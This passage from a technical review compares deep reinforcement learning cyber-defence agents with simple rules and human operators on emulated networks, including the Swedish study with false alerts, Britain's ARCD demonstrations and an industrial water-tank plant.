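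A simple calculation shows why a single alert is such weak evidence. Suppose that an attack on a particular office computer is under way in one step out of 200, and that a real attack triggers an alert 90 per cent of the time. With a false-alert rate of 3.3 per cent, the probability that an alert is real is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.9}{0.005 \times 0.9 + 0.995 \times 0.033} \approx 12\%$$

The penalty is 2.5 points per step for isolating the computer and seven for losing it, so isolation is worthwhile only if the attack would otherwise succeed with a probability above 36 per cent. For a shutdown, the threshold is 71 per cent. Counting other machines the attacker could reach from there would lower both thresholds. A second, independent alert would raise the probability of a real attack to 79 per cent and justify either response. In practice, the same employee doing the same harmless thing may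 trigger both alerts, in which case the second adds very little evidence.

Adding users roughly doubled the losses that the heuristic and the agent trained without noise suffered against the guided attacker. Losses against the exploratory attacker rose by only 5 to 14 per cent. The researchers suggest that this attacker's own scanning already set off alerts among the office computers.

The ranking also depends on how heavily outages count relative to intrusions. With users present, the noise-trained agent prevented 1,228 points of losses to the guided attacker but lost 4,157 points through its own defensive actions. To justify using it, an organisation would have to give intrusions about 3.4 times as much weight relative to outages as the experiment did. Against the exploratory attacker, the agent would still break even if intrusions counted for 29 per cent less. A company with valuable secrets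 and a hospital that cannot do without its computers could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

For several rounds, Lore was not working properly, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed the fault only when the do-nothing defender scored just as well. After that, they began each day by running Lore against an undefended network to check that it still worked.

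### What training with noise changed

The noise-trained agent chose to do nothing 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the heuristic and 85 per cent for the other DRL agent. With users present, waiting more often reduced the cost of defence by 55 per cent against the exploratory attacker and 65 per cent against the guided one. Losses to the attacker rose, but by far less than the cost of defence fell.

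An agent trained with perfect alerts learns to treat every alert as real, which is the right policy in the simulator. Nyberg and colleagues found that the heuristic was the most efficient defender in simulation when no alerts were false or missing. One of the DRL agents overtook it only when the alerts became unreliable. Learning therefore helped only when the evidence was ambiguous enough that a simple rule overreacted.

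Noise in training was still lower than on the range, at 1 per cent compared with 3.3 per cent when users were present. The false alerts in training also occurred at random, whereas real ones follow employees' habits. Training with the measured rates and patterns might reduce the cost of defence further, but the study tested only one level of noise.

Better alerts might help more than better training. The researchers sorted the monitoring software's alerts into attack steps by hand. To avoid missing attacks, they included most of the alerts they saw, whatever the cause, so some of the false alerts result from that choice. They also based the sorting on a week of recorded activity by Lore and the simulated employees, which means that knowledge of Lore shaped the agents' input even though the agents had never trained against it.

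### The human operators

Against the exploratory attacker, the human operators lost about a quarter as many points as the do-nothing defender and a third as many as the best automated agent. They stopped this attacker about as well as the most aggressive DRL agent did, at less than a tenth of the cost of defence. Against the guided attacker, they averaged 73 points worse than the do-nothing defender, and only one of the three people who faced this attacker did better than the do-nothing defender.

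Only five people took part, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one, for one episode each. But their scores all fell between −3,497 and −2,372, far better than any automated agent's average with users present, so the human advantage over these particular agents is unlikely to be luck.

The reason for the advantage is less clear. The operators could read the details of an event on the monitoring software's dashboard, while the agents received only a simplified record of which attack steps had apparently happened on which machines. A person who sees that an administrator ran a routine command can dismiss the alert, but the agents' record leaves out that detail. Giving people the simplified record, or giving the agents the full logs, would show how much of the gap comes from information and how much from judgement. The study did not include a language-model agent,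 which could read the same logs as the operators.

### Britain's demonstrations on military equipment

The British programme that Hicks and colleagues mentioned is called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD). It ended in March 2025, after funding more than 100 projects with over £20 million from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*, from the engineering consultancy that led the work on defenders, describes several tests outside pure simulation:

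- The company BMT and its partners deployed a team of DRL agents on Dstl's stand-in for a Royal Navy platform management system, the kind of system that controls a ship's machinery. Dstl wrote a layer of software between the agents and the equipment to reduce the sim-to-real gap.
- Exalens, a security company, and Frazer-Nash installed a "cyber first aid" agent on a drone. The agent contains an attack or recommends a response to an operator without specialist skills. An earlier version had defended a small robot against a real attack.
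- Another team trained agents in the PrimAITE simulator and moved them to an emulated network. It then began work on a transfer to PalisAIDE, a full cyber range, where a different company, QinetiQ, would evaluate the agents.

*Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (Frazer-Nash, 2025) describes the test on naval equipment as a world first for a representative military industrial control system. The demonstrations are good evidence that engineers can connect a learned policy to such equipment and have it carry out responses, but weak evidence of how well it defends, because neither account gives scores, false-alarm counts or a comparison with a simple rule for these tests. Frazer-Nash also has an interest in presenting its own programme as a success.

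ARCD also planned its first exercise with human attackers, a limited five-day test of a graph-based agent on an emulated network, but the exercise had not taken place when the newsletter appeared. It would address an important weakness of the Swedish study, which used an automated attacker.

### An agent for an industrial plant

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) gives a much fuller account of the industrial agent that Pogorelec reported on. OT stands for operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical processes. The study's plant is software, with three supervisory computers, two controllers and two simulated water tanks running in separate software containers.

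The attacker tries to gain control of a supervisory computer and use it to tamper with a tank. The defender can reset a computer, a tank process or everything at once, or it can wait. It loses ten points per step for a corrupted tank, two points for resetting a computer and three for resetting a tank process. Every 30 seconds, the defender receives six counts of the data packets moving between parts of the network, but no security alerts. Both the attacker and normal operations affect these counts.

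To simulate this, Le and Stadler had to know how the packet counts depend on what is happening in the plant. The model's 7,500 states and seven defensive actions make 52,500 combinations. Measuring each about 2,000 times would have taken roughly 100 million measurements and almost a century of running time. They instead collected 40,000 measurements in 14 days and simplified the model so that the packet counts depend only on the attacker's current action. The simulator therefore ignores any change in traffic that a reset causes, although resetting a machine on the emulated plant gives it a new address and sends that address to other machines.

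Le and Stadler's best agent combines PPO with a particle filter, as their CAGE 2 defender did. It trained for five million simulated steps, which took about an hour but would have taken nearly five years on the emulated plant. They then tested it on the emulated plant for 20 episodes of 50 minutes against each of three scripted attackers, one of which avoids machines that the defender has recently reset.

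The agent's costs on the emulated plant were close to those of an agent that could observe the true state of the system. Its results differed between simulation and emulation, which Le and Stadler expected because the simulator is only an approximation. They show the size of the gap only in charts. Agents that received the packet counts directly, without the filter, did worse in both settings, and they did worse with four steps of history than with one. In this problem, a good estimate of the attacker's position seems to matter more than a longer history.

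The agent also beat a rule that used the same estimates and reset a component when its expected cost passed a threshold. But the published comparison covers only the simulator, so it doesn't show which copes better with the move to real software. As in CAGE 2, the filter relies on a model of the attacker's behaviour, a weakness Pogorelec points out. Le and Stadler did not study other networks or attack types, and left safety constraints on the agent's actions to future work with an industrial partner.

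### Moving a policy between simulators

Researchers can study the sim-to-real gap more easily by moving a trained policy from one simulator to another, because they know exactly how the two differ. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) did this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* by translating each simulator's observations and actions into a common format. Some policies kept working without retraining. A hand-written translation was enough when the simulators were similar, but when they differed more, the policy also needed a learned adjustment to its input.

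Their study concerns attack agents, so it isn't direct evidence about defenders. A defender's policy also depends on how much harm an outage does and how often alerts are false. If the policy had learned the wrong values for either, translating the format would not correct it.

### Conditions tested so far

| | Tested on emulated networks | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| Network changes | Removing up to three of 37 machines | New kinds of machine, new services, a reorganised network |
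| Alerts | Real monitoring software, with false alerts from simulated employees | Alerts from real employees, or alerts that an attacker triggers on purpose |
| Attackers | Automated tools and scripts | People who study the defender and adapt to it |
| Duration | Up to two hours, from a fresh start each time | Weeks or months without a reset |
| Size | 37 machines | Enterprises with thousands of machines |

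This table covers the DRL defenders with published scores. Small changes to the Swedish agents' network had no significant effect on any defender's score. This was an easy test, because none of the three removable machines was on the guided attacker's route. The unfamiliar alerts were a harder test and lowered every automated defender's score.

Human attackers could do much more damage than Lore. Even in the simulator, Nyberg and colleagues' defenders performed significantly worse against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. KEEP and H-MARL Expert also performed significantly worse against new attackers in CAGE 4.

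Larger networks would make false alerts harder to manage. At the same rate per machine, a company with 3,700 computers would have 100 times as many false alerts as the Swedish network, and an agent limited to one action every 30 seconds could investigate or act on only a small fraction of them. Longer operation adds a different problem, because the Swedish agents could not switch a machine back on and their mistakes accumulated until the range was reset. This lost them points over two hours, but over several months even a cautious agent would gradually shut down the network unless it could also learn when a machine was safe to reconnect, or had people to do that for it.
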